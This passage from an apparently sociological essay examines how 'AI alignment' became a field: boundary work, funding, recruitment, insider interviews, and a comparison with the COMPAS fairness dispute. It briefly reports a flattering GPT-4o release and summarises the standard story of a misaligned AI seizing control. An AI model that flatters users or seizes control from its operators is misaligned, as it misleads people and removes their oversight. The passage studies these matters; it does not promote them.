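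If boundary work explains much of alignment's rise, we should expect people to dispute who does "real" safety, especially where jobs and grants depend on the answer, and to adjust their definitions to suit the audience. Evidence that they kept to one definition even when it put them at a disadvantage would count against Gieryn's account. Christiano's case is ambiguous, because a narrow definition gives up some topics but also excludes rivals. Gieryn's account needs to be applied carefully, because it can explain both narrow and broad definitions by self-interest.

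Gieryn's study of phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, bears more directly on closure. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its champion George Combe invited the public to check his claims. Anatomists answered that only trained people could judge. Edinburgh University refused Combe a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Some phrenological ideas later entered respectable psychology without him. Similarly, the alignment field could accept a critic's objection while the critic remains outside the field, and counting whose papers get published would not reveal this.

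### Cooperation without agreement

People who disagree about what a field is for can still work together. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how people did this at a zoology museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution, but he depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and a wealthy patron, who did not all share his scientific aims. Grinnell gave collectors exact instructions for gathering and recording specimens, so their work was useful to him whatever their reasons for doing it. The groups also shared some objects of interest, such as the species they collected and the terrain of California. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning things loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but firm enough for every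 group to recognise as the same thing.

A boundary object needs a flexible meaning and an arrangement for getting work done, and people have to move between the loose common version and their own tighter ones. In *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, Star (2010) protested that readers had focused on the flexible meaning and neglected the rest. "Alignment" looks like a candidate because MIRI's theorists and a company's product managers can both use the word, but a shared word that everyone interprets differently isn't enough to qualify.

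The ranked answers behind InstructGPT are a better candidate by that standard. The contractors who ranked them often disagreed with one another, but engineers could still turn the rankings into a score. OpenAI's customers got more useful replies, and Christiano got practice for aligning stronger systems. Nobody had to settle first whether the project was a product improvement or preparation for superintelligence.

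If this account is right, we should see groups cooperate without agreeing on what alignment means, whether or not anyone keeps the word vague on purpose. The account would be wrong if groups refused to work together until they had settled the definition, or if they shared the word but never exchanged data, methods or staff.

Star and Griesemer also discuss the obligatory passage point, an idea from the sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law. It addresses why one group ends up in charge, which boundary objects don't explain. An ambitious group reinterprets other people's aims so that achieving them depends on its own work, and then defends that position against competitors. InstructGPT fits this description. Companies wanted helpful, inoffensive chatbots, and alignment researchers had a method that produced them.

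But OpenAI could still bypass this passage point in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT‑4o despite the doubts of the team in charge of its tone. The later rule that bad behaviour could block a launch, and OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra, suggest that bypassing it has become harder. Star and Griesemer expected several passage points rather than one because several groups try to establish their own at once, and in an AI company those groups include the people who track daily users.

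### Diagnoses hidden in remedies

The political scientist Carol Bacchi starts with a proposed policy and asks what problem it implies. She argues that every proposal contains a diagnosis, whether or not anyone states it. If a government offers women training courses to get more of them into senior posts, it is treating their lack of training as the problem. Bacchi then asks what the diagnosis assumes, where it came from, what it leaves unexamined and what effects it has. She recommends asking the same questions about one's own proposals.

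Soares and Fallenstein mainly proposed mathematics as the remedy, which implies that the problem was ignorance of how a powerful reasoner would behave. The InstructGPT team used feedback from raters, so they treated the problem as a model that had not learned what its users wanted. Researchers can pursue either remedy without asking who should control the model or whether to build it. Bacchi's question applies equally to critics, since anyone who proposes outside audits has assumed that the problem is companies nobody can check.

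This method is a good way to find what a framing omits, but it does little to explain why the framing spread. It can also make silences too easy to find, because every proposal omits nearly everything. An alternative that a writer considered and rejected, as Yudkowsky did with giving up the technology, does not count as a silence.

In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) look for the source of such diagnoses in the organisations that align models. These organisations have to choose who rates a model's answers, how to settle disagreements between raters, what the model must refuse and which risks come first. Sarkar and Faik argue that these choices follow institutional logics, the ideas of what is reasonable and legitimate within a market, profession, state, corporation or community.

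A business may also use a second logic, such as safety or community, alongside its commercial one. Sarkar and Faik call the mixture a hybrid if the second logic really guides decisions, and call the second logic hijacked if the business uses it only to persuade. They check whether the second logic lasts, whether it shapes core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the organisation has a settled way of handling conflicts between the two. They first set aside decisions where the second logic could not sensibly apply, such as tuning a model's low-level numerical settings, which nobody expects the public to help with.

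OpenAI's conflicts make the last check the most informative. The company seems to have put growth first in the "Code Orange" of October 2025. In September 2026 it put worries about the model's behaviour ahead of a planned release. These two decisions are too few to classify the company.

The framework is also untested. Sarkar and Faik's worked example is an invented university that buys an AI tutor, and they call its mixture of professional and market logics a hybrid partly because the supplier's contract is long. A long contract is evidence that the commercial side will last, but it is little evidence that the professional side will. Their account would be weakened if companies, universities and charities made the same alignment decisions in the same circumstances, because the institution would then make no difference.

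Sarkar and Faik want to examine institutions as well as models, and they call their subject "societal AI alignment". Readers therefore encounter their objection to the usual way of posing the problem as a contribution to alignment research. This is evidence of uptake, but it is less clear whether it is also evidence against closure, because researchers in the field may be engaging with the objection or merely classifying it as alignment research.

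### The principle of symmetry

Most of the steps in these theories would work as well for a false idea as for a true one, partly by design. In the 1970s the sociologist David Bloor objected to explaining false beliefs by social causes, such as ambition or class interest, and true ones by saying that people had followed the evidence. He proposed the principle of symmetry, a rule that the same kinds of cause should explain both. It doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally good, or that evidence never changes anyone's mind.

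The Edinburgh anatomists were right about phrenology, and they were also protecting their posts and reputations. Combe held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Experiments by one critic, the philosopher William Hamilton, found the opposite. Combe did not give way. He thought he was right, compared himself to Galileo, and defended phrenology as an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. The anatomists would have had the professional interests that Gieryn lists even if Combe had been right.

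Frickel gave Muehlhauser a modern example from climate science, whose opponents organised first and succeeded in blocking policy. Climate scientists responded with better data and better organisation. Both sides needed to organise, so organising is not evidence that either side was right about the climate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a well-organised framing has a 60% chance of spreading whether or not its supporters describe the problem correctly. Its spread is then no evidence about whether they are right. If the chance is instead 60% when they are right and 30% when they are wrong, its spread doubles the odds that they are right. None of the theories includes such figures. A critic therefore can't infer from alignment's spread through grants and friendships that it doesn't deserve its place, and a defender can't infer that the framing spread because the problem is real, even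 if it is.

Haas comes closest to giving truth a role. He wrote that epistemic communities "do not necessarily generate truth", but he thought competing groups could converge on more accurate beliefs over time. His test is whether experts withdraw when the evidence contradicts their claims. It is one of the few tests in this literature that a sound framing should pass more often than an unsound one.

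The contrast between 2002 and 2014 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. The people worried about AI became better organised, but the machines also improved, and either change could have made the worry easier to take seriously. To separate their effects, one needs cases where the two factors don't change together, such as a real problem with poor organisation, a doubtful problem with good organisation, or the same researchers before and after a failure they could inspect. Symmetry also applies to alignment's rivals, so anyone who explains alignment's spread by money, status and networks has to ask how far the same things explain the spread of research on fairness.

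## Interviews, funding and careers: who carried the framing

If Frickel and Gross are right, alignment should have spread along with grants, jobs and places where recruits could meet. Interviews and funding records mostly fit that prediction. They also show more disagreement inside the AI safety community than its critics describe, but they are poor evidence about whether the community's growth left anyone else worse off.

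### Four places where the community works

In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, recalled noticing the community when she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She described a tightly knit group that attended AI events but stayed outside the mainstream. By 2022 the group had a very rich patron in Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had set up the FTX Future Fund to support effective altruist and longtermist causes. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists think that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. Ahmed and four colleagues wanted to know how the money would affect a group that was already so close.

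FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing. Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in *First Monday* in 2024. Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge a research area through grants, training, career advice, forums and prizes. They asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going, and argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's, which also required recognised expertise and a policy aim, so it is less surprising that the community meets it.

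They looked at four sites, starting with web forums and career advice, where newcomers learn which problems matter. On another podcast, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. She said it recommended AI safety partly because many people worked on ethics and hardly anyone worked on existential risk. Its job board pointed readers to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and the British government.

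The neglectedness argument gets weaker as it draws more people into the field. One recruit adds 2% to a field of 50 people but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000, so each recruit should do less good than the one before, unless the problem has become more urgent or easier to work on. Ahmed thinks the topic is no longer neglected. People who still recommend working on it need a different reason, and the rapid improvement of AI systems may well be one.

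At the second site, forecasting, members estimate when AI will gain certain abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues saw moral convictions and claims to knowledge merging in practices like this. On the podcast, Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The question is fair, but giving a date at least lets critics hold forecasters to account, and most beliefs about future machines don't include one.

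The community has also paid people to argue against its forecasts. In April and May 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded an exercise in which 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 argued with 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The foundation's staff helped find the worried participants, which suggests that the network was small.

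Research papers were the third place where the framing spread. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" that follow from the use of machine learning, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote them as evidence that researchers define the field by catastrophe. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the matter is urgent. Ahmed complained on the podcast that researchers in the field define safety so loosely that nobody can point to measurable signs of progress. That criticism is fair to MIRI's mathematics but less fair to InstructGPT, whose developers measured their gains.

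Prize competitions are the best evidence that funders wanted to hear objections. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of superforecasters found informative. The fund said its interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that others had not examined enough. FTX collapsed before the December deadline. Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023, and *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* records that six entries shared $225,000. One critic objected that a foundation would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on such a judging panel.

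Other prizes took the problem as given. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, asked for new benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and its *USD250k in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entrants had to find ways to measure safety, and had no reason to ask whether it was the right thing to measure. The two earlier contests were more open, but their questions were about timing and risk. A critic could have won by arguing that the danger was remote, but an argument that an aligned machine merely serves its owner would probably have been harder to present as relevant.

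The picture of a single close community partly reflects where Ahmed and colleagues looked. They began with the Future Fund's grants, which led them to people one network already knew. They still found less committed people at the edges. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy out a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed also kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some people therefore took up the community's work or company without sharing its convictions, which is evidence for uptake and slightly against moral standing.

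The ethnography appeared in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher, and that the contributors helped review one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative or too sweeping. These critics felt unwelcome in computer science journals, so they created their own venue and helped referee each other, much as the safety community has done for similar reasons.

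At least one response from the field, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), accepts Ahmed and colleagues' observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. It proposes a code under which researchers would have to publish their research materials and document their work well enough for outsiders to challenge it. Nobody knows yet whether researchers will follow the code, which would correct research habits but leave the field's goals unchanged.

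### Seventeen insiders

FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected.

In the standard story, someone builds a capable AI system whose goals differ from its operator's, and the system seizes control. Seven interviewees accepted this to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Some of the others worried more about extreme inequality, a gradual loss of human power or the collapse of institutions. The researcher David Krueger thought the underlying problem was that people are very bad at coordinating globally, as they have been on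 climate change, and a perfectly obedient model would not fix that.

Gillian Hadfield, whom the interviewer counted among the field's experts, went further and questioned what alignment is supposed to aim at. She said that people with technical training often assume everyone can agree on some "human values", whereas social scientists think norms come from how people deal with one another. Hadfield wants AI systems to have normative competence, the ability to work out which rules are actually in force. Her example was the mask signs that stayed up after the pandemic. Most people knew that they could ignore them, but also that a hospital might be different. She contrasted this ability with being a "good little obedient model".

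Nine people thought the community had relied too much in the past on long theoretical arguments, and eight thought it had been too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which safety concerns had helped to bring about, was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared it to finding that people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Four thought that members deferred too much to a few leaders. Richard Ngo added that the community favoured people who were already concerned about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants. If he is right, people who doubt the premises can be kept out without any hostility, simply by not being hired.

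The 17 respondents probably disagree more than the community as a whole, because the interviewer chose them partly for the diversity of their opinions. No one from MIRI was available, although many respondents criticised it. Everyone in the sample was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. So the interviews are good evidence that insiders argue about causes and remedies, but they can't show how insiders treat someone who rejects the danger altogether.

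These findings can both be true, because people can share forums, jargon and funders and still disagree about what will go wrong. Some of the insiders also shared Ahmed's worry about the influence of a small group. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that AI safety had become prominent in policy debates, which makes it more alarming if the whole movement depends on a few people's judgement.

### What other AI professionals argued about

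Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 people with more ordinary jobs, mostly managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers, whom they found through the public attendee lists of LinkedIn events about AI. They conducted 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part both times. Half lived in the United States and 14% in India.

The topics they discussed came from a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles about AI and about 1.4 million posts on the subject from verified Twitter accounts. The analysis represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. It then searched for a small set of lists that could be combined to build the rest. The words closest to each list in this set show which topic it represents.

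Anthis and colleagues sorted the arguments they found into three debates. The first, about method, was whether AI comes from rules that experts design or from abilities that emerge as systems get bigger. The second, about mind, was whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a person. The third was about morality, especially whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

None of these debates is named after alignment, which suggests that the framing was less common in the wider industry than in the main laboratories, although some participants may have had alignment in mind when they talked about speed. This evidence is weak, because a topic that newspapers and Twitter users seldom mentioned was also less likely to come up in an interview. The third debate does count against a broad version of the closure claim, since at least some people working in AI thought it was an open question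 whether to slow down.

Anthis and colleagues think that frames move between professionals and the public, and that people change them along the way. They borrow a model of how this happens inside a company, where employees propose rival frames and attack each other's, and the company then either adopts one or postpones the decision and keeps using several. OpenAI's arguments over flattery and daily users look like a contest between frames that the company never settled.

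### The money

At first, small grants had a large effect on the field. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI that year, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, so a single foundation could decide much of what they worked on.

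*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compiles data on grants and describes a field that once had one donor, but in which government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The new public funders included bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute started a £15 million research fund called the Alignment Project, a clear case of official uptake of the term. Investors also put some $268 million into safety start-ups, presumably because they expect these firms to find customers.

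Grants often didn't come before the research, which is evidence against the view that donors bought a field and governments then inherited it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, received only about $1 million in the grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted, but attracted some 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Part of the explanation may be that AI companies, rather than philanthropists, pay for such work through salaries, which don't appear in grant records. In governance, by contrast, funding was ahead of publications.

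In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that far more funding goes to the view that AGI (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) is coming and will transform society than to work on the everyday harms of AI. She may well be right, but she gives no figures. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how much attention that takes up. He gave no sum for fellowships with other aims, so his figure doesn't show how lopsided the spending is.

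A fair total would also be hard to calculate. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wider definition, a grant to test hiring software for bias counts as AI safety funding, but an effective altruist donor would probably count it as ethics funding. Research on stopping chatbots from producing racist abuse could count as either. Someone who wanted to show that one side was badly underfunded could do so by choosing the definitions.

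Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety and now criticises it, noted in the same podcast that firms such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon had put billions of dollars into the leading AI developers. That is far more than the $268 million from investors, and the 2015 grants were smaller still. Safety and ethics researchers have been competing over a minor part of the money in AI, while the companies control the rest.

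### Recruits

By 2025 more than a thousand people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI. *Building the field of AI safety* attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to people who recruited and trained others. It calls for more such recruiters, so one would expect it to rate their contribution highly. It argues that an hour of field-building can lead to many hours of research. *Now What Why Field Builders Need More Skin in the Game*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this "pyramid scheme argument" fails if everyone recruits, because nobody is left to do the research.

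MATS, one of the best-known routes into the field, is a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, who teach them which questions are worth asking. If a framing passes from one generation of researchers to the next, this is a likely place for it to happen.

Good pay makes it harder to judge people's motives. Ahmed mentioned that someone might earn $400,000 working on alignment at Anthropic, and a person could take that job without believing the world might end. Still, most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest, and some of the work was unpaid. Not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which looks for divisions between the two fields, says that effective altruism heavily influenced the direction of safety research, but it could have done so even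 if most safety researchers weren't effective altruists.

Field-builders have also paid for people to work outside research. Ahmed says philanthropists fund journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and worries that some arrive with the safety community's assumptions and pass them on as news. She also estimates that around a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field. Newsroom editors can still check the fellows' work, and neither claim shows whether any of that work was slanted or what readers learned from it.

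Ahmed's most serious charge was that she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another to leave out or play down a project's connection to effective altruism. A philosopher had asked her whether the community had rules like those requiring researchers to disclose tobacco industry money, and she said it was the opposite. She did not say how common this advice was. Where people followed it, they deprived readers of a fact they needed to judge the work, and one can object to that while thinking the research is excellent.

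### Is the community too insular?

Critics often say that people worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this let them escape academia's baggage but may have lost them some of its strengths. Two of FAR AI's interviewees said that publishing on forums is faster than going through journals, but that the work gets less peer review and researchers in the wider field never see it. Two others thought that many safety people had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism, sexism and concentrated power because they considered extinction "infinitely more important". Adam Gleave pointed out that the technical problems are often the same, since stopping a model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether one can align it at all. A commenter on Transformer's article agreed that the community was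 insular and thought it was bad at reaching the public even when it tried, because it offered abstract calculations about billions of future lives and few human stories.

Holly Elmore suspected that the isolation was deliberate. She remembered people in the community complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that it was less fun than before. This is one person's recollection, but such complaints are hard to reconcile with the community's enthusiasm for recruiting, unless members wanted more people like themselves.

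Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for decades, connects the isolation to a particular mistake. Asked what had gone wrong in field-building, he said it had put problems in "a dangerously narrow frame". In his view, the field assumes without examination that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with one point of view and a drive to survive. Animals evolved these traits, but developers don't have to build them into AI systems. This criticism is more useful than a general complaint about cliques because people can check whether new systems behave like single creatures with lasting goals, and whether safety researchers change their plans if the systems don't.

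Defenders reply that the problem needed its own institutions because the existing ones ignored it. This is convincing for the early years, since probably no university department would have hired Yudkowsky to work on Friendly AI in 2001. Evan Hubinger made a related defence of MIRI in an interview with FAR AI. He said much of its research was theoretical because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and he thinks the best work has become empirical now that such models exist.

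The reply is less convincing for later years. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a young field with no conference of its own, but with workshops and panels that were a regular part of the biggest AI conferences. By then the mainstream was accepting safety researchers. Once governments were also funding the work, a lack of alternatives could no longer explain why the community hired people who already agreed with it.

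Publishing at mainstream conferences solves part of the problem, because machine-learning reviewers can catch bad experiments, a check that forum posts may lack. But these reviewers are probably no better placed than forum readers to judge Hadfield's objection that there is no fixed list of human values to align a model with. Researchers could therefore persuade all of computer science and still not hear from the people most likely to question their goal.

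### What would have happened otherwise

Interviews and grant records cover the people who joined and the projects that got money, but hardly anyone records what a person would have done instead. For example, the grant record for the professor who spent FTX money on a semester without teaching doesn't show whether they would otherwise have studied discrimination by AI systems or taught an introductory programming course. Only in the first case did the grant draw work away from ethics research. In the second, the students lost a teacher.

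Whether safety funding displaced other work depends partly on where the money came from. Bankman-Fried was giving to causes he already favoured, and there's little reason to think he would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software. Public money is different because many fields share a science agency's budget. Ahmed told Overthink that the safety community's philanthropies had helped create grant pools of around $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. If the agency contributed some of its own money, other research could have lost out. Places in congressional offices are also limited, so Metcalf's fellowships might have displaced other advisers even though private donors paid for them.

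The collapse of FTX removed a major funder within days, which is the closest thing to an experiment on how much funding mattered. Before the collapse, Ahmed had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead, so it did not depend on that particular fund. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and governments began to spend heavily the following year. Nobody can tell how the community would have fared if it had lost the funder without its subject becoming famous, or the reverse.

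A training programme such as MATS could provide better evidence by following the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, who should be similar, and checking what both groups are working on five years later. If most of the rejected applicants are working on alignment anyway, the programme matters less than its supporters and critics think, but it matters a good deal if most have gone into fairness research or left AI. The comparison would still include only people who already wanted to join.

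## Comparison: how fairness and trustworthy AI became standard goals

Interviews and grant records describe alignment's supporters, but they can't show whether its rise was unusual. "Fairness" and "trustworthy AI" are useful comparisons because both went from specialist terms to standard aims of companies and governments in roughly the same years, and neither relied on LessWrong or effective altruist donors. If all three framings share a feature, those donors probably didn't cause it.

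### The COMPAS dispute

Computer scientists were studying discrimination by automated systems well before most of the public heard of it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces this interest to data-mining researchers in the 2000s and says that a news investigation later increased it. ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, published that investigation, *Machine Bias*, in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept its calculations secret, so defendants could not find out why they received a particular score. The scores drew on 137 questions, and the factors included education and whether the defendant had a job.

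ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
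| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share with a higher-risk score among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share with a low-risk score among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share who reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, which is what a judge reading the score needs to know. It called the unequal errors a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. In response, ProPublica's reporters accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. They quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective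 and biased from the defendant's.

The two standards are easy to confuse. In the same answer, ProPublica's reporters wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants and 23% of comparable white ones. Those percentages are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend, not of those scored higher risk. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the error rate that the reporters mistakenly described was slightly higher for white defendants.

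### Why both standards can't hold

A hypothetical tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 100. In each group, 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, which meets Northpointe's standard, and it catches 80% of future reoffenders. The only difference is that 50 people in group A will reoffend, compared with 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
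| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Mistaken flags | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. The tool's designers could remove this difference by flagging 12 more harmless people in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 20%. But then only 16 of the 32 flagged people in group B would reoffend. A flag would mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B, and a judge would have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

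Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. No program can avoid this, because it follows from the definitions. Chouldechova calculated that to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County down to the white rate while also equalising predictive value, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let predictive value differ.

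In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group, the average score of people who won't reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who will. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those things is nearly true. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

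The Broward County figures are less reliable than the algebra. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a data error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A tool could then seem equally predictive of reoffending for both groups because it predicted arrests equally well.

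### From jail to metrics

Broward County's judges used COMPAS scores mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. Someone reading about this in 2016 might have asked whether a secret commercial formula should play any part in that decision, or whether so many people should await trial in jail. Much of the discussion that followed among computer scientists was about which measure of fairness to use.

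The proofs did not require researchers to treat fairness as a technical problem. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to say how anyone should resolve the conflict. But other researchers can build on a theorem by relaxing a condition, looking for the best trade-off or writing a program that achieves it. Computer scientists have much less to publish on whether courts should use risk scores.

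In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum agreed that bias was real, but argued that treating it as a computing problem drew attention away from its social causes and from the question of which systems should exist. Face recognition is the clearest example. A system that often misidentifies Black people is unfair to them, but correcting the fault gives the police a better tool for watching them. In a talk, Powles said it would be a tragedy if a few large companies got to define the technology's future.

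Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made the complaint more precise. They described five "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat a piece of software as though it were the whole system:

- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system. A developer might guarantee that its risk thresholds treat races equally, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the scores only some of the time, or overrule them more often for some defendants than for others.
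- The portability trap is reusing a tool where people have different concerns. Even two courts in the same country may differ too much.
- The formalism trap is taking a formula for the full meaning of fairness. The law, for example, cares a great deal about procedure. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but could have fired the same person legally for another reason.
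- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness may give less weight to other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation, that have no score.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology. Designers who start with the software and work outwards never reach the question of whether to build it.

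Selbst and colleagues also borrowed an idea from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who noticed that people sometimes end a dispute by redefining the problem as one they can already solve. If designers agree that fairness is a mathematical property, they can declare a system fair once it satisfies the formula, regardless of what happens in court. A company could similarly declare its model aligned if it measures alignment by how often raters prefer the model's answers.

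In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) also objected to the word "bias". He pointed out that sociology had long used more specific terms and theories for much of what AI researchers called bias.

Fairness researchers gave these critics a hearing. Selbst and colleagues presented their paper at the field's own conference and described themselves as scholars who had been invested in the work they were criticising. Two years later, Andrus and colleagues found the field increasingly open to discussing cases where a technical fix is not desirable, such as police use of face recognition. San Francisco had already banned its police from using it in 2019.

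### What the measurements made possible

Defenders of metrics can reply that without metrics nobody could have shown that anything was wrong. ProPublica never saw Northpointe's formula and didn't need to, because it could compare the scores with later arrests. There had been little evidence before that. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 American risk tools with a colleague in 2013, told the reporters that she could find no substantial set of studies on whether such scores were racially biased.

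Researchers can also use numbers to describe a harm in terms a court would understand. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which a high score lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups is that amount multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates, if a high score added a year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not. She also warned against giving up on such tools because of "negative headlines", since a large literature has found them more accurate than professionals' judgement. Removing a biased score leaves the decision to a judge who may also be biased, and whose errors are harder to count.

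But measuring a disparity did not guarantee that people would notice it. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied another risk tool, using records on 532 men in a work-release programme. He found it had wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. Ten years later ProPublica borrowed his method and started an argument that continues today. By then courts used risk scores more widely, machine learning was fashionable, and a newsroom was publicising the result.

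*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) defends metrics on practical grounds, arguing that "some fairness is better than no fairness". It urges researchers to ask whether their work increases fairness in the world instead of measuring it against an ideal. This argument is strong when people will use a tool anyway, but weaker when improving the tool persuades them to keep a practice they would otherwise have abandoned.

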